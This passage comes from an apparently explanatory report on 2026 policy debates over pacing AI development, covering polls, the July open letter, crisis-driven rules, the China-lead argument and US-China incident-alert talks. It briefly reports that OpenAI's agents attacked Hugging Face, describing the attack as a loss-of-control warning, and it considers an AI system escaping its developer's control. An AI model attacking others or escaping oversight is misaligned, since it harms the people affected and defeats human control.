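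There is little sign that the accord satisfied people who wanted stronger action. Support for data centre moratoriums grew in November, and in December a California senator proposed limits on research computing, less than a year after the state's transparency law took effect. But many supporters of these measures care more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI. Support for safety rules might also have been stronger without the accord.

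New York is better evidence for the worry, because it ended up with a transparency law instead of the stronger bill its legislature had passed. It is unclear whether the governor would have signed the original bill if the weaker version had not been available.

The July open letter suggests that a modest request can build support. It asked for work on the tools needed for pacing rather than an immediate slowdown. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, it had roughly a quarter as many signatories as the top AI companies had technical staff, though some signatories may have had other jobs. Within two months, the AI Futures Project had published four ways to slow companies down, and Amodei had endorsed pacing. The letter was probably not the only cause, because OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July.

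IFP identified three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and building the option to pace is a good response. It found some evidence for the first, considered the other two hard to measure, and noted that the letter did not specifically justify any of them. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence about how large the danger is.

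Public opinion also favours some restraint. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

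These answers do not show support for any particular limit. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want retraining for truck drivers, tests before release or a worldwide halt. But the concern crosses party lines, so a politician who proposed stronger rules would not have to rely on only one party's voters.

### Do crises lead to crude measures?

IFP expects that if governments have no good options ready when AI causes serious harm, frightened voters and politicians will demand action and get badly designed rules. A government that waited for a crisis might then end up with stricter limits than one that had acted earlier.

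A Commerce Department order in June 2026 shows how blunt a hurried measure can be. The department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The order therefore treated a doctor in London the same as a foreign spy. Officials cited national security concerns that CFR describes as "undefined".

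Other events of 2026 fit IFP's prediction less well. The Hugging Face attack was the year's clearest warning about loss of control, yet the federal government responded with voluntary measures. Sanders had introduced his moratorium bill four months before the attack. An incident that killed people could produce a much stronger reaction, but we can't predict what kind from this year's politics.

The technology available to governments offers better support for IFP's claim. Without tools to check on a rival, an agreement to slow down might mean shutting down most AI chips for a time, as the AI Futures Project also warns. If engineers had already developed equipment that let chips run existing models but not train new ones, people could keep using AI during the slowdown. Politicians might still choose a crude measure, but they would have a better alternative.

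### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Trump's objection applies to any limit that binds only American companies. If Chinese companies carried on without the limit, the United States could lose economic and military advantages, and a dangerous model built in China might still cause a catastrophe. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

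Amodei agrees that the United States should stay ahead, but thinks it can do so at a slower pace. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, limited to what they could verify. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He argues that coordination would give companies time for alignment work without the United States losing its lead.

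The AI Futures Project thinks a US slowdown would be worthwhile even without an agreement. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe. If it did not, American regulators would still gain experience that could help with a later treaty, and companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. If American companies stopped and China kept its present pace, the lead would disappear in that time. If American companies continued at half speed, it would last about eight to 16 months. But the group estimates that the lead would last longer after a complete halt, about a year, because Chinese companies would have less American work to learn from. These figures make a temporary slowdown much easier to defend than a permanent cap on American companies alone.

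In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much a lead in AI is worth. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei has not shown how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

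Keeping export controls while seeking cooperation also makes diplomacy harder. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials have reason to distrust a safety plan that also aims to keep China behind. But if the United States gave up the controls first, it would have less to offer in negotiations and a smaller lead if the talks failed.

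The two governments have begun discussing a narrower subject. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that they warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Export controls were not part of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

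In a November 10 speech, Bessent said Trump had ordered a dialogue with China on superintelligence. The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the planned U.S.-China warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

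The channel resembles part of the second stage of Scher and colleagues' scenario, but the two countries have not completed the first. It could help them respond to an AI system that escaped its developer's control, but it would not show whether either country was keeping to a limit on training, so a treaty would still need the verification tools that IFP and Barnett want governments to fund. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty. It wanted the two sides to share their fears about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate its speed.
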